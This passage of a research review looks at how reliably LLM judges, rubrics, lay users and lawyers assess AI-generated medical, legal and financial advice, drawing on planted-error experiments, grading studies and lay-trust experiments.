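Consistent LLM judges can also hide an important disagreement among experts. In the Thai bar study, the three examiners were divided on a point that the grading rules didn't cover. Of 26 LLM judges, 22 gave scores in or near the range that fit the majority's reading, and none reproduced the minority's reading, which was also defensible.

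## Planted errors and unforeseen answers: what fixed criteria miss

Agreement between graders doesn't show whether a rubric can separate good advice from bad. A more direct test is to make one part of a good answer worse, grade both versions and see whether the score falls. At the University of Oxford, Farrow, Li and colleagues ran this test on medical answers for *When Rubrics Fail* (2026).

The experiment used 500 questions from HealthBench, nearly all of HealthBench Professional, and about 500 questions from LiveMedBench, a benchmark of real medical cases collected online. OpenAI's model o3 answered each question. Another model then planted one error in a copy of each answer, changing as little else as possible. An LLM judge graded each original and its flawed copy separately, using the benchmark's own rubric.

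The researchers drew 13 types of error from published studies of medical AI and revised them with clinicians. A dosage error pairs the right drug with the wrong dose or schedule. A threshold error gives the right advice with the wrong number, such as an incorrect blood pressure target. Under-triage means advising someone who needs medical attention to wait, while over-triage means sending someone with a minor complaint to hospital. Other types include invented studies, unjustified confidence and missed contraindications (reasons a particular patient must not take a drug).

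Two models had to agree that an error type suited the answer, since an answer that mentions no drugs can't contain a dosage error. Software limited the size of each edit, and another model checked that the error could affect the patient's care and that the text still read smoothly.

Two reviewers then checked each of 117 HealthBench pairs. Of the twelve reviewers, five were doctors, and the rest were medical students, physiotherapists and a pharmacist. In 80.3% of reviews, the reviewer thought the error could change the patient's diagnosis or care. For example, both reviewers objected when an answer about a child's ear infection suggested aspirin, which can cause a dangerous condition called Reye's syndrome in children. The two reviewers gave the same verdict on 69.2% of pairs. In one pair, they disagreed about an invented study that supported a correct statistic about hair transplants. One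 thought it might make the patient more likely to consent, and the other thought it wouldn't affect the patient's care.

### Measuring whether the score fell

Farrow and colleagues summarize the results with a measure called paired AUROC. Each pair counts as 1 if the original scores higher, 0.5 if the two versions tie and 0 if the flawed copy scores higher. The measure is the average:

Paired AUROC = (pairs favouring the original + ½ × ties) ÷ all pairs

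Suppose a rubric scores the original answer higher in 30 of 100 pairs, scores the flawed answer higher in 10, and ties in 60. Ties count as half, so the paired AUROC is (30 + 30) ÷ 100, or 0.60. A rubric that always scored the original higher would reach 1, and one that did not distinguish between the versions would average 0.5.

The measure does not account for the size of the difference, so a rubric that deducts one point for a hundredfold overdose scores the same as one that deducts ten. The measure also gives the same 0.60 to a rubric with 20 correct verdicts, 80 ties and no mistakes, so the separate percentages are worth reading.

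| Benchmark | Original scored higher | Tie | Flawed copy scored higher | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

A flawed copy can score higher than the original by chance, because the judge marks every criterion afresh for each version and sometimes marks the same unchanged passage differently. When Farrow and colleagues repeated the HealthBench grading with the same judge, the outcome changed for 13% of pairs. If this noise favours each version equally often, about 11 of the 31 percentage points in the original's favour are also due to chance. On that rough estimate, HealthBench's rubrics registered only about one planted error in five.

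HealthBench Professional, the benchmark OpenAI recommends for measuring progress, has only about two criteria per question, so a planted error usually affects none of them. The recommendation can still be sound, because a benchmark can rank models well by average performance even if it rarely detects a single wrong fact. But a high score is poor evidence that an answer contains no dangerous mistake.

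A better judge helps a little. On a separate set of HealthBench pairs, paired AUROC was 0.608 with GPT-4.1 as the judge, 0.619 with GLM 5.2 and 0.656 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini was much better than GPT-4.1 at penalizing unsupported extra diagnoses, but none of the three scored above 0.55 on threshold errors.

### Why wrong doses and thresholds escape

The original answer scored higher in most HealthBench pairs for only three of the 13 error types. The table leaves out failure to seek information, which had only six pairs. The last column shows how often the rubric had no case-specific criterion about the content the error changed.

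| Planted error | Reviews saying it could change care | Original scored higher | No relevant criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage | 100% | 73% | 24% |
| Wrong treatment | 94% | 61% | 45% |
| Missed contraindication | 94% | 57% | 47% |
| Over-triage | 72% | 47% | 47% |
| Omission of a critical step | 94% | 34% | 35% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 78% | 31% | 41% |
| Overgeneralization | 67% | 20% | 64% |
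| Wrong dose | 100% | 20% | 72% |
| Unsupported extra diagnosis | 72% | 19% | 80% |
| Invented evidence | 50% | 19% | 95% |
| Overconfidence | 67% | 18% | 79% |
| Wrong threshold | 100% | 16% | 88% |

Reviewers unanimously considered wrong doses and thresholds serious, yet these errors rarely lowered the score. A doctor who writes a rubric for a question about chest pain can foresee that a good answer will send the patient to hospital. The doctor will probably include this as a criterion, and an answer that recommends waiting will lose the points. But the doctor writes the rubric before seeing the answer, and can't foresee every number it might contain. If a criterion is "recommends paracetamol for the pain", an answer that recommends a hundred times the safe dose still meets it.

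Case-specific criteria therefore help only if they state the specific fact altered by the error. For each criterion, Farrow and colleagues compared the marks for the original and the flawed copy. Case-specific criteria about other content did no better than chance (0.508). Criteria about the altered content scored 0.616 for wrong doses and 0.638 for wrong thresholds. These figures are still modest, perhaps because a criterion counted as relevant to a dosage error if it mentioned the drug, even if it didn't state the dose.

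Longer rubrics don't solve the problem by themselves. On HealthBench questions with two to six criteria, the original won about 88% of the pairs that weren't tied. With 16 or more criteria, there were fewer ties, but the original won only 68% of the remaining pairs. Each irrelevant criterion adds another chance for grading noise to break a tie in the wrong direction.

In a separate experiment, Farrow and colleagues had models grade 490 pairs of correct and false answers from MedHallu, a set of medical questions. With a generic rubric of 12 items, such as medical accuracy and completeness, the small model Qwen3-14B reached a paired AUROC of 0.58 and GPT-4.1 reached 0.79. With about 29 specific criteria per question, they reached 0.79 and 0.83. So a detailed rubric mostly makes up for what a weak grader doesn't know. Strong graders also benefit on difficult cases, where the specific criteria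 raised GPT-4.1 from 0.64 to 0.79, but only to 0.66 without the criteria that stated checkable facts. The test favored the specific rubrics, because the model that wrote them had seen most of the research summary behind each correct answer.

A doctor judging the whole answer without a rubric might well notice a hundredfold overdose, but the study can't show this because no human graded these pairs. LLM judges seem less likely to catch such errors. Farrow and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which models asked to evaluate answers missed more than half of the planted flaws.

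### Two remedies and their costs

An obvious remedy is to add the known error types to the rubric. Farrow and colleagues wrote one criterion for each of their 13 types, worth −7 points, and regraded the HealthBench answers. The judge identified 90.6% of the invented evidence, 86.4% of the over-triage and 61.8% of the wrong treatments. It identified only 2.2% of omissions, 16.7% of wrong thresholds and 30.8% of wrong doses. Telling the judge to look for wrong numbers helps little if it doesn't have the correct ones.

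The judge's success at detecting invented evidence was mostly misleading. When the researchers replaced the invented studies in 30 answers with real ones published after 2024, the judge still reported fabrication in 29 of the answers, and it did so in eight of ten answers that cited older real studies. It seems to have treated almost any study it didn't recognize as fictional, so this criterion would penalize an answer for citing recent research. The criterion about failing to seek information was also unusable, because the judge found that fault in about 45% of the original answers.

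The other remedy is to check an answer's claims against outside evidence. Farrow and colleagues tried this on 380 pairs that the rubric had scored as ties. GPT-4.1 split each answer into about 32 claims on average, ran a Google search for each claim and classified whether the results supported it. The system extracted the planted error as a claim in 88.7% of cases and labelled it unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 295 of the 380 errors. It did especially well on wrong doses and invented evidence, which the rubrics had largely missed.

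But it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers, or about 210. If a developer used it on an equal mix of original and flawed answers, roughly four in ten of the answers it flagged would have no planted error. Some of those answers may have been flagged correctly, because nobody had verified that the originals were correct. A search restricted to reliable medical sources might do better. The researchers considered one such system, but it produced about 170 claims per answer and they couldn't afford to check them all.

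### What planted errors can't tell us

Planting an error in an answer allows a clean comparison because the two versions are otherwise almost identical. But planted errors are artificial. A model that misunderstands a patient's illness will often get the diagnosis, treatment and urgency all wrong, which would affect more criteria than one altered sentence does.

The overall figure of 0.599 also depends on the mix of errors. HealthBench had 436 pairs with invented evidence but only 55 with under-triage. If models' real mistakes were mostly under-triage, the same rubrics would perform much better. The study measures how often a rubric misses an error that is present, not how often answers contain errors.

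A benchmark with a low detection rate can still be useful for comparing models. If a type of error lowers the score one time in five, a model that makes it often will score lower over thousands of questions than one that rarely does. Averaging doesn't help with errors that the rubric detects no better than chance, such as wrong thresholds. Missed errors matter more when developers also train models on the scores.

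### Polished judgments that failed the exam

A single mistake can also make a legal answer worthless, and a judge may overlook it even when the rubric covers the subject. The clearest example is the Polish study mentioned earlier, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025). It tested three models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. Each model wrote a judgment on a case that the research team hadn't seen in advance. The official committee and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, both marked the judgments.

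| Author of the judgment | Total out of 100: committee / GPT-4o | Legal provisions out of 30: committee / GPT-4o | Language out of 10: committee / GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 / 88 | 0 / 28 | 7 / 8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 / 90 | 0 / 28 | 7 / 8 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 / 85 | 0 / 28 | 3 / 8 |

As the judge, GPT-4o nearly agreed with the committee about the language of the two better judgments but differed widely from it on the law. Claude's judgment cited provisions that don't exist, GPT-4.1's addressed a problem that wasn't in the case, and Bielik's was dated before the appeal it decided. GPT-4o also scored the three within five points of each other, while the committee put 29 points between the best and the worst.

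GPT-4o had eight criteria taken from the committee's documents, and the correct legal analysis. One criterion, worth 30 points, was whether the judgment used existing, necessary and applicable laws. The rubric therefore covered the fault, but so generally that GPT-4o had to check every citation itself. A narrower criterion, such as "identifies the main issue as the ban on supplementing documents under Article 107(3)", would have made it harder for a fluent but faulty judgment to pass. Even the committee was at first impressed by how professional the judgments looked.

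The study's title is too sweeping for evidence from three judgments by one outdated judge, and a current model would probably detect more. But the experiment does show that a judge can be given the right answer and still not use it.

### Writing fatal errors into a rubric

To pass the Polish exam, candidates need at least 50 points and must avoid any "cardinal error", a mistake serious enough to fail them whatever else they get right. None of GPT-4o's eight criteria contained that rule. Nagl recommends that examiners define such errors before grading, because examiners often disagree about which mistakes should fail a candidate.

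The rule can be a deduction or a cap. Suppose a rubric for an eviction question has 30 positive points and a pass mark of half. An answer earns 25 points but gives the tenant a filing deadline that is a week too late. A deduction of 8 points leaves 17 out of 30, or 0.57, which is still a pass. A cap of 0.40 on any answer with a wrong deadline fails it. The cap suits this case better, because good advice about the hearing doesn't help a tenant who has already lost by default.

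A lower limit on scores can also hide serious errors. If an answer can't score below zero, further mistakes don't change its score once it reaches zero. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, weights errors by severity and allows negative scores for this reason.

Caps on the whole score can be too harsh for ordinary faults. *LegalScope* (2026), which compares models' legal reasoning on exams and on real cases, went through three versions of its rubric. The original checklist gave too many answers top marks, and a stricter second version took off too many points for ordinary omissions. The final version dropped most of the caps, so an answer that cites no legal authority gets zero for its citations but can still earn limited credit for its argument. Limited credit is reasonable when a citation is missing, but not when a deadline is wrong.

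A fatal-error rule also makes the judge's mistakes more harmful. If a rubric had failed every answer containing a claim that the Oxford search system marked as unsupported, it would have failed more than half of o3's original answers. Nagl points out that nobody has tested whether such a rule would have changed the Polish result. The safest errors to treat as fatal are those that can be checked by software or against a stated fact, such as a cited provision that isn't in the statute book or a date after the deadline.

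### Good answers that depart from the reference

A fixed rubric can also penalize a correct answer that the rubric's author didn't foresee. German courts have dealt with this problem because law exams control entry to the legal profession. Under 1991 decisions of the Federal Constitutional Court, examiners may not mark a solution wrong if it is defensible and the candidate argues it consistently, with weighty reasons. They may still give it a lower mark if the argument is weak.

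LLM judges may not give candidates the same latitude. The judge for the German benchmark *BenGER* (2026) compares each answer with a single reference solution. According to Nagl, it disagreed with human graders most about presentation and about results that candidates reached by different reasoning. An answer needs 50 out of 100 points to pass, so losing a few for an unexpected approach can turn a pass into a fail.

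The Thai bar study suggests the same danger, since none of its LLM judges reproduced the minority examiner's defensible reading. But its examiners disagreed about the same answers, and the study did not test candidates who took a different approach. Nagl found no study that had deliberately given an automatic grader of legal answers a set of defensible alternatives. The danger is therefore plausible, but its size is unknown.

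Some alternative answers are easy to allow for. If competent lawyers could disagree about whether a client should settle, the criterion "advises the client to settle" should become "recommends settling or going to trial, and weighs the cost against the chance of winning". The answer then earns credit for its reasoning, whichever option it recommends.

Grading is harder when a different conclusion changes which steps the answer needs. Suppose a rubric for an eviction case gives four points for deciding whether the landlord's notice was valid, and six for working out the tenant's other defences if the notice was valid. An answer that defensibly finds the notice invalid may never reach those defences, in which case it can score at most 4 out of 10. If the judge marks the other defences "not applicable" and removes their six points, the same answer can score 4 out of 4, even though it does less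 analysis than answers that work through those defences.

Nagl's solution is to write a separate path through the rubric, with its own steps, weighted so that equally good work earns equal credit. Here, the path for an invalid notice could give six points for explaining how to raise the defect in court, warning that the landlord may serve a new notice, and saying what to argue if the judge disagrees. The grader must also record why a step is missing, and must not choose the more generous path for an answer that contradicts itself, since a model could then get the better score by arguing both sides.

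German law also forbids examiners to punish the same mistake twice. If a student wrongly decides that the notice was invalid, the examiner judges the later steps against the student's own decision. This is fair to students but suits advice less well. A tenant who is wrongly told that the notice is invalid, and so never learns the deadline for replying, may miss it and lose their home. A rubric meant to protect the tenant could reasonably penalize both the wrong conclusion and the missing deadline.

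No rubric author can foresee every good answer, so Nagl suggests sending unexpected approaches to the examiner. A rubric can also reserve up to a tenth of its points for a sound solution that nobody anticipated, if the grader gives a written reason. In the 31-point savings rubric described earlier, that would allow about three points for suggesting a card with an interest-free introductory period. The limit keeps graders from using the reserve as an overall judgment of the answer, but it also means that an excellent unexpected answer can't earn many points from it.

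Rubric authors could look for both kinds of failure before using a rubric by altering answers, much as Farrow and colleagues did. Nagl proposes that adding an invented authority must not raise the score, that removing a decisive reason must lower it, and that a defensible alternative must not lose credit. Testing only for errors would favour stricter rubrics, which are the most likely to reject good alternatives. But experts would have to decide in advance how each variant should affect the score, and their time is already the main expense. Each item in PLawBench, a set of practical Chinese legal tasks, took about three hours of expert work even without such tests.

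## Experiments with lay users: what expectations miss

A rubric that misses a wrong dose would do less damage if users noticed the mistake. Researchers can test whether users notice such mistakes by asking lay people to rate answers that experts have judged separately. In most of these experiments, participants give overall judgments, such as how much they trust the advice or how willing they are to act on it.

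### Medical answers that doctors doubted

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions patients had posted on HealthTap, an online platform where doctors reply. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, answered the same questions, and four doctors rated each AI answer for accuracy. Based on their ratings, the researchers classed 56% of the AI answers as high-accuracy and the rest as low-accuracy. NEJM AI published the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.

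They then selected 30 answers from each group and 30 from HealthTap's doctors. Ninety-six lay people each imagined being the patient and rated ten of the 90 answers without knowing who had written them.

| Lay rating | HealthTap doctors | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considered the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
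| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

The high-accuracy answers did better than the low-accuracy ones on every measure, so participants may have noticed some difference in quality. But a patient who ignored only the answers that seemed invalid would still have accepted 87% of those the doctors had doubted.

However, an answer could fall into the "low accuracy" group without being wrong, for example if three of the four doctors marked it "maybe" and the fourth approved it. The doctors also knew that AI had written the answers, which may have made them harsher. Six other doctors, who didn't know the source, found no significant difference in accuracy between the AI answers and HealthTap's, while doctors who did know rated the AI answers much lower. This bias matters less when comparing the two groups of AI answers, since the same doctors sorted both.

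Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, made a similar comparison with three models from 2025: ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Five doctors and ten lay people rated answers to 30 questions from a medical forum on Reddit, without knowing which model had written each answer. The doctors gave ChatGPT the best ratings for accuracy and completeness, and the lowest ratings for potential harm. The lay people rated all three models about equally well.

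That doesn't necessarily mean the lay people missed something important. They rated trustworthiness, ease of understanding and whether they could act on the answer, while the doctors rated medical qualities. The doctors also reported invented facts in fewer than 1% of their ratings, so there were few obvious mistakes to catch. A fairer test of current models would include answers that experts had judged wrong, and many more than ten lay raters.

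### A cheerful investment adviser

In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) tested which investments people preferred after taking advice from AI. They recruited 64 people at a university and had each play an investor described in a short text, such as someone who wants steady dividends. A chatbot based on Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, asked about their preferences and then discussed four companies with them. Participants then ranked the companies by how much they wanted to invest in each. A financial expert had already scored how well each company suited the investor being played.

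The researchers compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation. For each company, take the difference between the participant's rank and the expert's, and call it d. With four companies and no ties, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − (sum of d²) ÷ 10

Identical rankings score 1 and reversed rankings score −1. Someone who swaps the top two companies but otherwise agrees with the expert scores 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. Random rankings score 0 on average.

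In one of the study's two parts, 31 participants each tried two versions of the adviser, one instructed to be extroverted and agreeable and the other to be reserved and conscientious.

| Measure | Conscientious adviser | Extroverted adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the expert's ranking (−1 to 1) | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| "I am willing to use this advisor" (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.5 |
| Overall satisfaction (1 to 7) | 5.3 | 5.6 |
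| Adviser knows the stock well (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 6.1 |

Participants were more willing to use the extroverted adviser, although their choices after talking to it were further from the expert's. The difference in satisfaction wasn't statistically significant, and emotional trust differed significantly only among participants whose preferences both advisers had recorded fairly well. The study's summary therefore overstates the results when it lists greater satisfaction and emotional trust among the extroverted adviser's advantages. Takayanagi and colleagues also don't report a significant difference between the advisers in how closely participants' choices matched the expert's. It is plausible that users preferred the worse adviser, but a larger study is needed to test this.

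In the other part of the study, twenty-nine people tried one adviser that used the preferences it had collected and one that didn't. The match with the expert was 0.11 without personalization. With personalization, it was 0.48 when the adviser had recorded more than half of the preferences correctly and −0.23 when it hadn't. Participants in the −0.23 group tended to favor companies that suited their investor badly.

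Participants barely noticed whether the adviser was using their preferences. They rated the personalized version 5.7 out of 7 for understanding their needs and the other version 5.8. But they thought the personalized adviser provided more of the financial knowledge they needed.

### Legal advice with the source hidden

Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, ran three experiments with 288 UK residents in total. They wrote 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law, based on real ones from Reddit. GPT-4o and three British lawyers each wrote short answers. In the first two experiments, participants read nine answers from each source and rated from 1 to 9 how far they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice.

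| Experiment | Participants | GPT-4o | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, source hidden | 50 | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Second, source hidden | 78 | 7.08 | 6.82 |
| First, source shown | 50 | 7.42 | 7.30 |

People were more willing to act on GPT-4o's advice when they didn't know the source. The second experiment confirmed this with new participants, though the gap was smaller. When the answers were labeled correctly, there was no significant difference.

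In the third experiment, 110 people judged whether each answer came from a lawyer or a model. Given one answer of each kind, they would have ranked the lawyer's answer as more likely to come from a lawyer about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

Schneiders and colleagues didn't assess accuracy, so these results don't show that people preferred worse advice. The sample answers they published suggest that each source had strengths. One user wrote that their father had received a ticket under the "Road Traffic Offenses law". The lawyer worked out that this probably meant the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, and stated the maximum fine. GPT-4o repeated the user's name for the law and explained what it supposedly prohibited.

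In another example, a landlord had promised that dogs were allowed, then threatened to evict a tenant for keeping one. The lawyer's answer carefully analyzed whether a spoken promise can change a lease, but it didn't tell the tenant what to do. GPT-4o suggested contacting a housing charity if negotiations failed. A tenant could sensibly prefer GPT-4o's answer, even if the lawyer's analysis was better.

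The comparison may also understate what lawyers can do. The three lawyers were unpaid and had to be brief, whereas a lawyer would rarely give a client a one-paragraph answer. The researchers also cut passages where the lawyers restated the facts of the case, and those passages might have reassured readers that the lawyer had understood the problem.

People who say they would act on advice may not do so. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much to donate after discussing it with a language model, discussing it with a person, or getting no advice. They rated the models as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, yet donations didn't differ between the three groups. The human and AI advisers who suggested an amount recommended about £36 and £37 on average, so a large difference between the two advised groups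 was unlikely. Someone facing eviction may also take advice more seriously than someone deciding on a donation.

### How wording, length and tone affect ratings

The answers from GPT-4o and the lawyers differed in both content and style, so the law experiments can't show which mattered. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, separated the two. For each of eight financial decisions, they prepared three versions of the advice with the same facts, figures, main reasoning and recommendation. One was neutral and analytical, like a typical AI answer. The others imitated a certified financial planner and a member of an online forum.

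Each of 285 American adults rated advice on four of the decisions. Among participants who saw no source labels, advice in the expert style scored better than advice in the AI style on eight of ten ratings. The largest gap was 0.60 standard deviations, for how well the advice fitted the person's situation. Participants also thought the AI-style version was more likely to cause financial harm and to mislead someone with little financial knowledge, although both versions made the same recommendation. Lay ratings of safety can therefore depend on the style of the advice as well as on what it recommends.

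People preferred the expert style in this experiment but favored the model's answers over those of real experts in the law study, possibly because the expert texts differed. The researchers crafted their expert-style texts for the experiment, while the lawyers wrote quick summaries. Neither study shows that lay people generally prefer AI advice or human advice.

Fluency is one likely reason for people's preferences. In the medical experiment, participants rated the AI answers easier to understand than the doctors', at about 4.5 out of 5 compared with 4.0. The three groups of answers didn't differ significantly in length or on a standard readability formula, but some of the doctors' answers contained spelling mistakes and broken sentences, which the formula largely ignores. Spelling is a poor guide to whether the treatment is right, though a patient could reasonably object to an answer that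 is hard to read.

In the law experiment, GPT-4o's answers averaged 124 words and the lawyers' averaged 170, so length doesn't explain the result. GPT-4o's language was more complex, however, scoring 72 on Lix, a measure based on sentence and word length, compared with 57 for the lawyers. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that readers may have mistaken complexity for quality. But Kapadia and colleagues' participants found the expert style more readable and also rated it higher overall. None of these experiments varied complexity alone, so its effect remains unclear.

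A cheerful tone may have influenced the investors. The extroverted adviser used more positive words, while the conscientious one used more negative words and expressed more uncertainty. Takayanagi and colleagues read the conversations and found that the extroverted adviser focused on an investment's attractions and overlooked serious drawbacks, so users who liked its tone also heard less about them.

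Users can also be drawn to answers that agree with them. In the donation experiment, participants rated more sycophantic advisers, whether human or AI, as less manipulative. Similarly, a user who wants to withhold rent may trust an answer more because it encourages them to do so. The risk grows when developers train models on users' approval.

Newer models don't necessarily get better ratings for advice. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked people such as teachers, coaches and counselors to rate replies to Reddit posts about self-discipline, without telling them the sources. The raters preferred GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, where GPT-5 did slightly better. The ratings alone don't show whether the older model gave better advice or the raters liked its manner. The raters also had more experience of giving advice than ordinary users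 do.

Asking about clarity, safety and trust separately doesn't remove the influence of style. In *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), which appears to analyze the same experiment as Kapadia and colleagues' other paper, style, source labels and the type of decision explained about 10% to 15% of the variation in ratings of quality, trust and willingness to rely on the advice. Adding participants' other ratings of the same advice raised the share explained to between 69% and 83%. People may have trusted the advice because they judged it clear and safe, but their overall impression of it could also have shaped all their ratings (the halo effect).

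### Labels, prior trust and checking the answer

Source labels had smaller and less consistent effects than style. In the law study, lawyers' answers averaged 6.74 without a label and 7.30 with one, while GPT-4o's averaged 7.23 and 7.42. Participants may have felt they ought to trust a lawyer. But these averages come from two groups of 50 people, and the evidence that labels changed the gap between lawyers and GPT-4o is weak.

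Shekar and colleagues told 100 people that all the medical answers they would see came from a doctor, from AI, or from a doctor assisted by AI, regardless of the real source. The labels had little effect on most ratings, but the "doctor" label increased trust in the high-accuracy AI answers. It had no significant effect on trust in the low-accuracy ones.

In Kapadia and colleagues' experiment, a false human label raised ratings of the AI-style advice by 0.42 standard deviations, both for overall quality and for fit with the person's situation. A correct AI label raised the rating for fit by almost as much, 0.40, so only the gain in overall quality seems to depend on the false label. Hiding the source prevents such effects when researchers compare answers, but it also makes the test less like ordinary use, since people usually know they are talking to a chatbot.

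Users also bring trust from earlier experience. Which?'s *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice* combines a survey of that trust with an expert test. In September 2025, the British consumer organization put 40 questions about money, law, health and consumer rights to six AI tools. Its experts marked the answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility. Scores ranged from 55 out of 100 for Meta AI to 71 for Perplexity. ChatGPT, the most widely used tool in the survey, got 64.

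In the survey of 4,189 adults, about half used AI to search for information online. Of those, 47% trusted the results to a "great" or "reasonable" extent, as did 65% of frequent users. Using AI may build trust, or people who already trust AI may use it more.

These figures can't measure the gap between trust and quality that Which? considers worrying, because the people surveyed didn't rate the answers that the experts marked, and a score of 64 doesn't mean 64% of the answers were correct. The experts also looked for prominent warnings to consult a professional, so a tool could lose marks for omitting the kind of general disclaimer that Hagan found discouraging.

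The individual mistakes are more informative, because they show why users might not notice a problem. Researchers asked how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for an ISA, a British tax-free savings account. The allowance was £20,000, but ChatGPT and Copilot answered without correcting the figure. A user who believed the allowance was £25,000 would have had no reason to distrust the answer.

Evidence from doctors suggests that citations can make this problem worse. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 doctors, whose accuracy rose from 71% to 83% with help from a model. It then examined cases where the doctor and the model had disagreed.

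| Case | No supporting citation | Supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, model right: doctor adopted the correct advice | 34% | 77% |
| Doctor right, model wrong: doctor resisted the incorrect advice | 92% | 35% |

When doctors thought a citation backed up the model's answer, they accepted more good advice but also much more bad advice. The mistakes that came with convincing citations may also have been harder to spot for other reasons. Still, if trained doctors have this difficulty, lay users are unlikely to find it easy to check an answer from its sources.

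### What lay users can judge

Lay users know their own circumstances best, but the experiments give them little chance to show it. Participants judged advice for someone else's illness, lease or savings, and the investors had learned their preferences from a text of 150 to 200 words. Someone discussing their own retirement might notice much sooner that an adviser had misunderstood them. A real tenant also knows whether they can take a morning off for court or dare to confront the landlord, while an expert grader has only the facts in the question.

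But people can know their circumstances without knowing the technical terms for them. In Takayanagi and colleagues' study, some participants confused growth stocks with value stocks, and others gave contradictory answers about the industries they preferred. The chatbot recorded only 53% of the risk-taking investor's preferences correctly, compared with 89% for a human expert who held the same kind of conversation. The expert was apparently better at working out what people meant. A user may therefore reject advice that obviously doesn't fit, but miss a mismatch when the advice uses a term they don't know.

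Users can also judge better than experts whether they understand an answer. In Afolabi and colleagues' study, the ChatGPT answers that doctors considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for lay people to understand. The study had so few raters that this is only suggestive, but the problem is familiar. A doctor may give full marks to an explanation that a patient can't follow, because the doctor already knows what it means.

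Users may feel they understand an answer that they have misread. Researchers could test their understanding by asking them to explain what they would do next and by when. For example, a tenant might rate an answer as perfectly clear, then say they have a month to respond when the answer gave them a week. The rating alone would count in the answer's favor and leave the misunderstanding undetected.

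Lay ratings could also help to compare AI systems even if individual users miss most mistakes. In the medical experiment, participants rejected 13% of the low-accuracy AI answers and 5% of the high-accuracy ones. If that difference is real, thousands of ratings would show it clearly. But they would show a small difference in fluency just as clearly, so researchers would have to compare answers written in the same style to know that users were responding to accuracy.

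Finally, users can tell whether advice gives them something they can do, which legal aid users particularly wanted. The tenant with the dog had a charity to contact after reading GPT-4o's answer, but no obvious next step after reading the lawyer's. Users find it much harder to judge whether a step is wise. When Which? asked about a builder who had done a bad job, Gemini advised withholding payment. This advice is clear and easy to follow, but Which? warns that it could put the customer in breach of contract and weaken their legal position.

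## Lawyers' rubric scores compared with their side-by-side choices

Lawyers can often spot an unwise step that a lay user would miss, but their grades may still depend on whether they fill in a rubric or pick the better of two answers. For JudgmentBench, Yang and colleagues had 51 lawyers use both methods on the same set of legal tasks, then checked which method ranked the answers closer to their intended order of quality.

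Eleven of the lawyers volunteered through the pro bono programs of two large American firms, and the data company Snorkel AI recruited the other 40. Their median experience was ten years. The 30 tasks came from BigLaw Bench, a private collection that the legal AI company Harvey modeled on work at large commercial firms. Sixteen concern transactions, such as rewriting an indemnity clause in the client's favor, and 14 concern litigation, such as drafting questions for a first interview with a defendant. Experts had written a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria for each task, and other experts had reviewed it.

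### Answers of intended quality

Neither method can serve as the standard for testing the other, so Yang and colleagues fixed the quality ranking of the answers before anyone graded them. They had Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, write "excellent", "good" and "intermediate" answers to each task. The instructions set six qualities to the same level: depth of analysis, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and handling of ambiguity. The model wrote 50 versions at each level so that one unusually good or bad answer couldn't decide the result.

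A model told to write "excellent" work won't always write better than one told to write "good" work. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience thought the differences between the levels were realistic. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 preferred the excellent answer to the good one in 69 of 100 pairs, and the good to the intermediate in 67. Other ways of creating the levels produced up to 90% agreement with the intended order, but Yang and colleagues didn't want the choices to be too easy. The intended order is therefore a rough standard, and a careful lawyer would sometimes be right to disagree with it.

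For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level. The lawyer either scored all three with the rubric or compared the three possible pairs, with no option to call a tie. The method alternated from task to task, so nobody used both on the same task. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 choices.

### How choices become a ranking

Yang and colleagues combined the choices using the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each level a strength, s. The chance that a lawyer prefers A to B is:

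P(A beats B) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose 15 lawyers compare the answers to one task:

| Pair | Votes for the higher level | Strengths that fit | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and good | 10 of 15 | 4 and 2 | 4 ÷ 6 = 67% |
| Good and intermediate | 10 of 15 | 2 and 1 | 2 ÷ 3 = 67% |
| Excellent and intermediate | 12 of 15 | 4 and 1 | 4 ÷ 5 = 80% |

Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 fit these votes exactly. Real votes rarely fit any strengths exactly, so software finds the strengths that make the observed votes most likely. Only the ratios matter, since strengths of 40, 20 and 10 would give the same predictions.

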